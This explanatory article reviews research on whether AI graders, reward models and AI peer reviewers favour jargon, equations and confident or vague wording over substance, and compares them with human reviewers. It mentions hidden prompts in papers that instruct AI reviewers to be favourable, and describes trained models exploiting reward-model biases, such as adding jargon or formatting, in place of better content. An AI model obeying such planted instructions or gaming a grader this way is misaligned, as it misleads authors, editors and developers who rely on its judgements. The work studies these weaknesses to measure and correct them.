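# Jargon and Formal Trappings as a Way to Mislead AI Judges and Reviewers

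## AI graders and the features that can mislead them

An AI grader is a language model that scores or ranks text. Teachers use AI graders to mark student work, AI developers use them to compare and train other models, and scientists use them to review one another's papers. Critics of automatic marking have long suspected that programs give higher marks to text that looks expert, with technical vocabulary, equations or a confident voice, even when its substance is no better than that of a plainer text. Findings differ on how much current models do this, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of grader, varied different features and used different baselines.

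### Judges, reward models and reviewers

The most flexible AI grader is the LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) prompted to score an answer or choose between two. Developers rank chatbots by how often their answers win these comparisons. A reward model has the narrower job of scoring answers to help train another model. Developers first train the reward model on human choices between answers, then use its scores to reinforce the other model's high-scoring answers. A bias in the reward model therefore spreads to the other model, which learns to produce whatever scores well.

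An AI reviewer writes a review of a scientific paper and usually scores it. Some AI reviewers are official. King and Worthington (2026) note in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Others advise authors before anyone judges the paper. ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, offered authors feedback from a Google tool, following similar schemes at the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS and at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Reviewers never see that feedback. Much AI reviewing happens unofficially, when a human reviewer gives a submission to a chatbot.

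Scoring one text and choosing between two are different tasks. Scores allow a conference to set a bar for acceptance; a choice only ranks, and the better of two bad answers still wins. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If text A has score *a* and text B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability that a text is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula makes the recorded human choices likely. If people picked the more technical answer slightly more often, for whatever reason, technical wording alone can raise a text's score.

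According to the formula, such a bonus would do the most damage when two answers are close in quality. Suppose jargon is worth half a point. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the jargon-heavy one's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. If the plain answer is three points better, that chance rises only from about 5% to 8%.

### Formal trappings and honest technical writing

Formal trappings are features that signal expertise without adding substance. The most familiar is needless jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias in reward models and LLM judges, gives the example of a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight, whose technical version includes the phrase "physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Unnecessary equations are another such feature. They restate the previous sentence or define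 symbols that no later step uses. The headings "Theorem" and "Proof" can also appear over an argument that establishes very little. Statistical trappings include more decimal places than the data can support and significance tests that are irrelevant to the claim. Confident wording changes "the results suggest" to "we establish" without new evidence.

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "academic packaging" to mean dense jargon and complex mathematics that an AI reviewer may mistake for rigour. Obscure writing usually counts against a paper with human readers, but it may count against it less with an AI reviewer. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the criticisms that 12 models and human reviewers made of 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the human reviewers did, in one case by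 20 percentage points. This comparison covers only what the reviews discuss, so it doesn't show whether obscure papers also score higher.

Each of these features has an honest use. A technical term can be the shortest exact name for something, an equation may be the only full statement of a method, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. Confident language is appropriate when the evidence is strong. A grader therefore cannot identify trappings by counting technical words or formulas. A better check is to remove the feature, or restate it in plain words, and see whether the reader loses a claim or a way to check one.

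Hidden prompts, which are concealed text instructing an AI reviewer to be favourable, are a separate problem from formal trappings. They exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions, and a human reader of the page never sees them. Formal trappings are in plain view, and an author may add them in good faith. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy classes hidden instructions as research misconduct. No conference could sensibly ban superfluous equations in the same way. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026's organisers planted concealed text in submissions themselves and caught several hundred reviews that had involved a chatbot against the rules.

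### How researchers test for the bias

A researcher with a collection of real texts can start by measuring a feature, such as the number of formulas per 1,000 characters, and checking whether scores rise with it. This correlation means little alone, because better papers may contain more formulas and technical answers may run longer, so the grader could be responding to quality or to length. Comparing the grader's scores with human scores helps. If people who read the same texts show no such pattern, the grader is responding to something they do not value. But hurried readers can miss real merit, and if readers are themselves impressed by formal trappings, a bias they share with the grader will look like good judgement.

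Matched pairs, two versions of a text that differ in one feature but keep the same content, give better evidence of whether that feature causes a grader's preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues made theirs by having a language model rewrite an answer with more of the feature, then rewrite that version with less of it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any traces of machine rewriting would appear in both. For 100 pairs per feature, three people each chose a version, and the majority vote became the human verdict.

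The weak point is the claim that both versions have the same content. In the exercise example, the technical version also mentions a mechanism that the plain sentence omits, the breakdown of fat stored in fat cells. A grader that prefers the technical version may be rewarding either the jargon or the extra (if unhelpful) information. Short synthetic answers also differ from a full scientific paper.

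Two rates summarise the outcome. The skew rate is the share of matched pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the grader and the human majority disagree. Take ten invented pairs, each with a plain and a jargon-heavy version:

| Pairs | Grader prefers | Human majority prefers | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | jargon | jargon | agree |
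| 4–7 | jargon | plain | disagree |
| 8 | plain | jargon | disagree |
| 9–10 | plain | plain | agree |

The grader chose jargon in seven of the ten pairs, a skew rate of 70%. It disagreed with people in five, a miscalibration rate of 50%, which is the average for a grader choosing at random. People chose jargon in four pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that the target for the grader's skew rate should be this human rate, here 40%, rather than 50%, because readers may find some of the altered versions better.

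The two rates can differ. With a grader at 70% and people at 40%, miscalibration could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on which pairs each side picked. Both rates count only verdicts, so a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

In the remaining design, the researcher rewrites a whole paper without changing its data or results, then gives both versions to the same AI reviewer. The change in score is the score gain. This design is the closest to what an ambitious author would do, and it shows whether changes in presentation alone could raise a paper's score enough for acceptance. It cannot show which change raised the score, because a rewrite usually alters vocabulary, structure and tone together. Some of the gain may also be deserved, if the new version explains the same results more clearly. Wang and colleagues ran a narrower experiment that makes it easier to isolate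 the cause. They varied how strongly claims were worded in real ICLR 2025 submissions and compared the scores that two AI reviewers gave with and without the change.

### An ancestor: nonsense essays with top marks

The worry predates language models. Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities a marker cares about from the measurable stand-ins a computer can count. The stand-in for good word choice was the proportion of uncommon words. Four decades later, e-rater, the scoring software of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), still estimated lexical complexity from the rarity and length of words, according to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020). Its author, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares such stand-ins to a wall of books, which suggests a well-read owner even though a decorator may have bought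 the books by the foot.

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates spent four weeks writing the BABEL Generator, a program that turned one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish full of rare words. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The essay got a 6, the highest mark, from e-rater on a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to graduate school. Of 38 such essays, 16 got a 6 and none got less than a 4.

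Obscure vocabulary only partly explains the high scores. All but two of the 16 top essays were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman's full table of scores in *BABEL Generator* contains only five essays under 600 words, which received four 4s and a 5. The vocabulary was equally absurd throughout, so length must account for much of the difference. The experiment shows that e-rater could not detect an absence of meaning, but it does not isolate the effect of rare words on the scores.

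*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) cites an earlier ETS test in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5% is ten words in a 200-word essay, too few for a conclusive test. Cahill and colleagues also trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error and flagged only 76 of 434,656 real test responses. Perelman considers the detector unnecessary because candidates could not run the generator in an examination hall. They could, however, memorise long words and pad their paragraphs.

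Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, traced the scores of two neural-network essay scorers back to individual words. On BABEL essays, one of the two gave negative weight to rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and positive weight to common words. Yet shuffling all the words of an essay changed that scorer's marks by only about 1%. A grader can thus penalise obscure vocabulary while taking almost no account of meaning, so the direction of the bias has to be measured for each model.

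### How common AI reviewing has become

Scientific peer review has since become a large setting for AI grading. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The best-known later figure comes from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-written, and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, a policy it restated after complaints about poor reviews.

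Scores were also higher on average in fully AI-written reviews. Emi infers that the reviewers let the AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but less demanding reviewers may also be more likely to use a chatbot.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram's detector on reviews of known origin. It caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones, but it labelled as AI 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished. Even if half of all ICLR reviews were polished this way, that error would add only about one and a half percentage points to the 21% figure. Reviews that a model expanded from a human's notes are a bigger uncertainty, because a detector may count them as fully AI-generated even though a human made the judgement.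 Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, used a separately built detector and got a similar result, classing 20% of sampled ICLR reviews from 2025 as AI-generated, against 0.1% in 2022. For the journal *Nature Communications* the 2025 figure was 12%.

The newest figures come from ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions and assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned language models or permitted limited help from them. In an anonymous survey afterwards by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents under the ban reported using a model, as did 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. Pangram's detector classified 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% under the permissive policy. Since 77.5% of respondents under the ban reported no use, either some of them under-reported or the people who answered were more likely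 to follow the ban than those who didn't.

Most permitted use was modest, such as polishing a draft or understanding the paper. But 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. Prohibited uses included asking a model to assess a paper's quality, identify its strengths and weaknesses, or write the whole review.

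## The view that AI graders take the look of expertise for merit

Some researchers argue that AI graders favour expert-looking text because of how developers train them. A grader learns from examples of approval, not from a definition of merit, and it picks up whatever helps to predict that approval. Sound answers tend to win approval, but so may long answers, tidy lists, technical vocabulary and a confident tone. Technical vocabulary is also easier to detect than a sound argument. A grader that relies on it can do well in training and go wrong only later, when a writer uses the vocabulary without a sound argument behind it.

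Supporters of this view differ in how far they take it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, conclude that current AI reviewers work "more as pattern matchers than critical evaluators". Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, find them "easier to impress than to convince" and call the fault structural rather than a defect of any one model, though they accept that the fault has limits and that reframing a paper works better than polishing it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, go furthest, arguing that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews at all, in part because AI reviewers tend to make the same errors, while human reviewers' errors partly cancel out.

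Those three works are about AI reviewers, but most of the evidence on where such a bias might come from is about LLM judges and reward models.

### An earlier statement: style over facts

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case about LLM judges. It studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark in which a judge compares a chatbot's answers to 500 questions with those of an early version of GPT-4. The benchmark's rankings agreed well with public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less well with HELM, a collection of tests with known right answers (0.40). One small open model ranked above GPT-4, which Feuer and colleagues attributed to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers.

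They first asked four LLM judges to rate answers on five criteria and overall. Style had the highest average correlation with the overall score (0.999), followed by completeness (0.96), correctness (0.88), safety (0.73) and conciseness (0.11). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the same judge gave both scores, so its overall score may have influenced its style score as much as the reverse.

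A second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers spoiled the top-ranked model's answers in four ways and measured how far its score fell each time.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Maximum compression | 63% |
| An obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

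A wrong fact lowered the score far less than a rude tone did, as the view predicts. But the changes differed in size. The researchers altered only one fact per answer, whereas the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, and extreme compression can remove explanations that a reader needs. The first row is the most relevant to jargon: removing the model's unusual words lowered its score by only 8%, so a rich vocabulary seems to have contributed little. The experiment also relied on one benchmark and one small judge, GPT-4o mini.

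Feuer and colleagues argue that some bias of this kind is unavoidable. An instruction to pick the better answer doesn't specify how much each quality should count, so the judge applies its own weights. They conclude that such benchmarks are unsuited to their main role, measuring progress in alignment. Their experiments do not trace where the weights come from.

### From recorded choices to a trained model

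Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of this bias in the training data. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, a recorded choice between two answers shows which one won but not why, so a reward model can learn the labellers' biases along with their good judgement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found one such bias in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They varied how assertive answers sounded, which skewed how many factual errors people thought they saw.

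Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs used to train many leading open reward models. A language model labelled which answers contained jargon. When only one answer in a pair did, that answer was the preferred one 54.4% of the time. The figure for list formatting was 65.5%.

Most of these choices did not come from human annotators, although the study says they did. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compiled the collection, and their paper *Skywork-Reward* lists people as the source of the labels for only 17% of the pairs. An earlier reward model called ArmoRM labelled 73%, and GPT-4 labelled the remaining 10%. Any preference for jargon in the data may therefore come largely from another AI grader. Some of that preference may also be justified, because more than a third of the pairs concern mathematics, where the better answer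 could easily be the one with more technical terms.

Next, developers fit a reward model to the choices. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a bonus for jargon of

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18 points,

assuming that the answers are otherwise equally good on average. Nothing in the fitting limits this bonus to mathematics. The reward model can apply it just as well to a question about exercise, where the technical terms may add nothing.

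The last step, training another model with these scores, can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If two answers are equally good, a bonus of 0.18 points always puts the technical one ahead, and this advantage can recur over thousands of training steps. Adding a technical term is also easier than improving an argument. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) likewise argues that models can exploit a bias towards formatting, such as lists and bold text, more easily than they can improve their content, so training can amplify the bias.

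If a developer then prompts the trained model to act as an LLM judge, its verdicts may show the same preference. This would explain how a preference in a reward model's data could reach graders that were never trained on that data. The evidence for the last step is thin. Hosking and colleagues report preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes answers disproportionately more assertive. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested existing graders and did not train a model on a biased model's scores, so the amplification remains an inference for jargon.

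### How graders and people judged jargon

To measure the effect of jargon by itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues used matched pairs. In their exercise example, almost every phrase changes:

| Plain version | Jargon version |
|---|---|
| "Exercise" | "Physical activity" |
| "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" | "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" |
| "and body weight" | "and promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" |

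The jargon version is longer, with 15 words to the other's nine. In the experiment itself, the researchers tried to keep the two versions about the same length.

The method of rewriting an answer twice to make each pair comes from *RATE* (2024). GPT-4o added jargon to an ordinary answer, then rewrote that version in plain language, and graders compared the two rewrites.

Besides jargon, the study covered length, list structure, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The graders were four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

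The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs (their skew rate), and people chose it in just 20.9%. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs because people usually disliked the jargon, while the models favored the plain version only slightly.

This result does not fit the simplest form of the theory. If the two versions were otherwise equal, a reward model with any bonus for jargon should choose the jargon version most of the time. The bonus may still exist, since jargon often makes an answer less clear and a penalty for that could cancel out a small bonus. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that the reward model simply does not detect the loss of clarity.

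A grader that picked the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs at random would have a miscalibration rate of

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

The real reward models did no better than this, predicting human opinion on these pairs about as well as random picks.

Across all five features, the results look more like a real preference for the features themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in each feature between two answers with the choice between them. The correlation averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. But the results differ greatly from feature to feature, so the average is a poor guide to jargon. For instance, the models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed.

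The results on vagueness support the view better than those on jargon. The questions were mostly about research on language processing. One version of each answer made a few specific claims, while the other touched on many topics and sounded comprehensive without explaining any of them. In one example, the vague version has headings such as "Technological Approaches" and "Prospective Trajectories". The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, and their choices again differed from the human verdict more than half the time. The human judges here were experts, and they agreed with one another more than the judges of any other feature did. However, they had also written the study and knew what they were testing.

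The three LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, not on jargon. They also chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. These results matter more for peer review than the reward model results do, because an AI reviewer is usually a general language model with a prompt. They suggest that an answer that sounds comprehensive is more likely to mislead such a grader than one full of technical terms.

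### Retraining the reward models

If the bias comes from the training data, different data should reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained jargon, had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. They did much the same for each of the other features.

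For jargon, the skew rate fell by 25.8 percentage points to about 22%, almost exactly the human rate, and miscalibration fell by 17.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 31.1). Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.7 points, and rose slightly for list structure and sycophancy, though within the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

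The researchers also trained on jargon, length and vagueness together. This lowered the skew rate to just over 23% for jargon and from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, which is still well above the 33.7% rate for people. One round of extra training can reduce several biases at once, though not equally well.

The result is good evidence that a bias can come from training, because about a thousand examples were enough to change it. It also makes the fault look less permanent than "structural" suggests, at least in reward models. But the models may not have learned to recognise when jargon is useless. The answer with added jargon lost in every new pair, so they could improve just by avoiding jargon. Jargon miscalibration started above 50%, so it was still above 33% after falling 17 points, whereas a grader that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs.

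Such a grader would misjudge technical writing that needs specialized terms. The study did not test whether the retrained models had begun to mark down justified technical language, and RewardBench is too general to show whether they had.

### How far the results reach

The human verdicts on jargon are few and uncertain. The researchers removed ties and fully split votes, which left 91 of the 100 pairs. Their published agreement rate of 77.3% counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, which implies only about a third of the verdicts were unanimous.

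The readers were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, and they read answers to short, everyday questions. The jargon versions addressed a technically proficient audience and the plain versions addressed non-experts, so general readers unsurprisingly preferred the plain ones. Specialists reading about their own field might choose differently.

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, so they are less independent than they seem. Training on another dataset might produce a stronger preference for jargon, or none. All the graders in the study now have successors, so its percentages describe an earlier generation.

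Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the rankings. They tested the effect of confidence, though not of jargon, by adding a short expression of doubt to some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to one that expressed doubt. When the correct answer was the one with the doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. *BiasReducer* (2026), a later paper on correcting reward models, still includes confidence and hedging among the biases it covers, along with length and formatting.

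Fein and colleagues found that the bias toward long answers had reversed in some newer models. They gave each model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem together with a correct answer, which was either concise or padded to more than twice its length. The oldest model chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, chose it less often when it was padded. They penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one.

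This reversal fits the claim that training creates the bias, but it undermines any general claim that AI graders reward padding. A developer who teaches a reward model to distrust jargon might overshoot in the same way.

Fein and colleagues had some success with a more targeted correction. They compared a model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which they differed most consistently, and removed that component before the model produced its score. This reduced the biases about doubt and length without much loss of accuracy elsewhere. It did not work for sycophancy, because the signal for agreeing with the user overlapped with signals the model needed to recognise good answers. Jargon could present the same difficulty. Experts use more technical terms than novices, so a reward model that ignored them would lose some information about quality.

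## The view that AI reviewers already match people, who are fooled too

Defenders of AI reviewing compare it with the human reviewers a journal can get, who are often late, hurried or unfamiliar with the topic. If AI reviews are already better than theirs, some weakness for technical language may be acceptable. Using AI may not even add this weakness, because people also give credit for equations and jargon that they do not understand.

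### Paid experts against an AI reviewer

The strongest evidence on performance comes from King and Worthington at Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, who set out to compare AI with human reviewers at their best. Their institute runs a service called rapidPeer, which pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. The experts read the whole paper without knowing who wrote it and write at least a page and a half of advice. The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, since ten manuscripts had two reviewers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

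Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, then reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the same instructions as the human experts and no other tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

King and Worthington chose GPT-5.5, from the rival developer OpenAI, as the judge so that no model would grade its own developer's work. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven areas applied to the manuscript: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each relevant area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it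 both times. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each, without knowing which review came from an AI.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading only the two reviews | AI review won 132 of 134 pairs; two undecided |
| GPT-5.5, reading the manuscript as well | AI review won at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Three former editors | AI review preferred in 26 of 30 judgments |
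| Incorrect claims in AI reviews (matched condition) | 57 of 1,039 checked (5.5%) |
| Incorrect claims in human reviews | 152 of 956 checked (15.9%) |

The AI reviews also led in all seven areas and cited no invented sources. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that a figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins where the text gives 132, but the difference is too small to matter.

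The editors' verdicts are the most useful evidence for anyone who distrusts an AI judge. Editors who were guessing would have been extremely unlikely to cast 26 or more of 30 votes for the AI reviews. However, the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could tell which review looked more careful and helpful, but not easily whether its criticisms were right or whether it had missed the paper's main problem.

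Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, makes this objection and prefers studies in which a paper's authors judge the reviews. One of these, by Lemberger and colleagues, found that authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concedes that authors are biased too, since they may prefer whichever review asks for less work. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a language model drew up the areas of comparison and that nobody checked them against areas people chose independently. Erz still thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

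Other comparisons are much closer. King and Worthington themselves cite two from 2026. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which ones an AI had written, and scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the website of a project that had scientists rate each criticism in a set of reviews, reports that GPT-5.2's full review equalled or beat that of the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. That is impressive against the best of several reviewers, but far below 132 out of 134.

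King and Worthington discuss several ways journals might respond, one of which Turner (2026) describes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. A journal would publish an official review prompt, which authors would use to revise their paper. They would then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they disagreed with it. The editor would compare that review with another from a private prompt and call human reviewers for hard cases. Turner would leave the decision about what to publish to an accountable person. King and Worthington also warn that relying on AI could narrow the range of perspectives in research and concentrate influence in a few AI companies. They did not test whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or whether AI could help editors decide what to publish.

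### A trial with 22,977 papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference in which the organisers generated an AI review of every paper in under a day, for less than a dollar each. The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The full system found 64% of the errors planted in test papers, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

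Each AI review joined at least two human reviews. It contained no score and no recommendation.

The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee decisions, and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated the reviews on nine criteria, on a five-step scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61) and thoroughness (by 0.48). Human reviews did better on the other three. Respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

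The raters all knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected their ratings. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members, because a bad review can keep their paper from being published, this mix would make human reviews look worse. It cannot fully explain the higher ratings for AI reviews, since authors as a group preferred them more strongly than committee members did.

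The written comments were less favourable. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 49% said the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, while 47% said it had found concerns that a human would have struggled to find.

This pattern of strengths is only partly reassuring when a paper uses formal trappings to mislead. A system that checks the mathematics is more likely than a hurried person to catch an invalid equation. But an unnecessary equation can be valid and still make a small contribution look important, and participants thought the AI reviews were weakest at judging the importance of contributions.

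### The equation that meant nothing

The defence also holds that people are no better protected. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, ran an online experiment with 200 people who had postgraduate degrees and experience reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation to one of the abstracts, varying which one between participants. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in its new place. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher.

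The equation did not impress participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The Aperiodical's *The nonsense math effect* (2013) reports that it slightly lowered ratings from people in mathematics and science. Eriksson's abstract includes medical graduates among those who were not impressed, but Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reports that they rated the equation favourably.

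Eriksson attributes the effect to excessive awe of mathematics among people who have not mastered it. His experiment is close to an ideal test of how an irrelevant equation affects readers, because the added sentence could not have told them anything about the research. But the experiment was small, and it was artificial because participants read two abstracts rather than whole papers and had no duty to check anything. A reviewer with the full paper might notice that the equation never appears again.

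The result therefore supports only the claim that some people are fooled. An editor can get some protection by sending a mathematical paper to a mathematician, but an editor in a field with little mathematical training may not know anyone suitable to ask.

### A fake lecturer and fake papers

The best-known demonstration of this kind is an older one, which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly described in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. They had coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. His audiences were 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, some of whom watched a recording. Their questionnaire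 responses were mostly favourable, and none of them detected the hoax.

The study had no control group that heard a sensible lecture, so it cannot show how much the nonsense lowered the speaker's ratings. It also cannot separate the effect of the technical vocabulary from that of the charm, the false credentials or ordinary politeness. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study with the original recording in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014). Their students also rated the lecture highly, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned from it. A questionnaire that covers only whether a speaker was interesting and well organised would miss the difference between enjoying a lecture and learning from it, and a review form with only one overall score might miss it too.

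In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles random computer science papers complete with graphs, citations and technical vocabulary. A conference accepted one of the papers. Other people later used the program in earnest. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé found more than 120 SCIgen papers in published conference proceedings, and in 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE began removing them.

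These papers are weaker evidence about human judgement than their fame suggests. The conference accepted the first one without any reviews, so it fooled no reviewer. Some of the later papers may have got through the same way, at events that would publish almost anything for a fee. SCIgen shows that a meaningless paper can get through a careless publication process, which is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer that at least reads every page. It doesn't show that competent reviewers read these papers and found them convincing.

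### The same answers, judged by people and models

Direct comparisons are more informative because people and models judge the same texts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Feuer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an LLM judge, which lowered scores far more for a rude tone than for a factual error.

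A judge with such a preference may have noticed the error and forgiven it, or may not have noticed it. A wrong date is harder to notice than bad grammar because the judge has to know the right date or look it up.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments on several qualities, including accuracy, instead of a single verdict. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The models could apparently detect more errors than their overall verdicts reflected. That favours the defenders of AI graders, because changing a model's instructions is much easier than retraining human reviewers.

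Guiming Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They took pairs of answers, altered one answer in each pair, and measured how often the verdict changed. Some alterations added a factual error or gender-biased content. Others added formal trappings, either a fake reference or richer formatting. Both the human judges, who were college students, and the language models were vulnerable, to degrees that varied with the judge and the alteration. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful today for its method and its human results.

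People and models are not always fooled by the same things, though. In matched pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the majority of human raters usually rejected the version with jargon, while reward models were almost evenly split. But a reader who dislikes jargon in an answer about exercise may still be impressed by an equation in a sociology abstract.

### Can a review itself be overrated for its polish?

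The evidence that AI reviews are better depends largely on graders, including AI graders. If those graders reward polish, they will favour AI reviews, which tend to be fluent and well organised. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tests this possibility. It uses 674 human reviews from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and 4,044 language-model rewrites that changed the wording but kept the judgments and arguments. Graduate students compared 50 pairs of originals and rewrites, and in 94% of their answers they judged that both versions would give an author essentially equivalent feedback.

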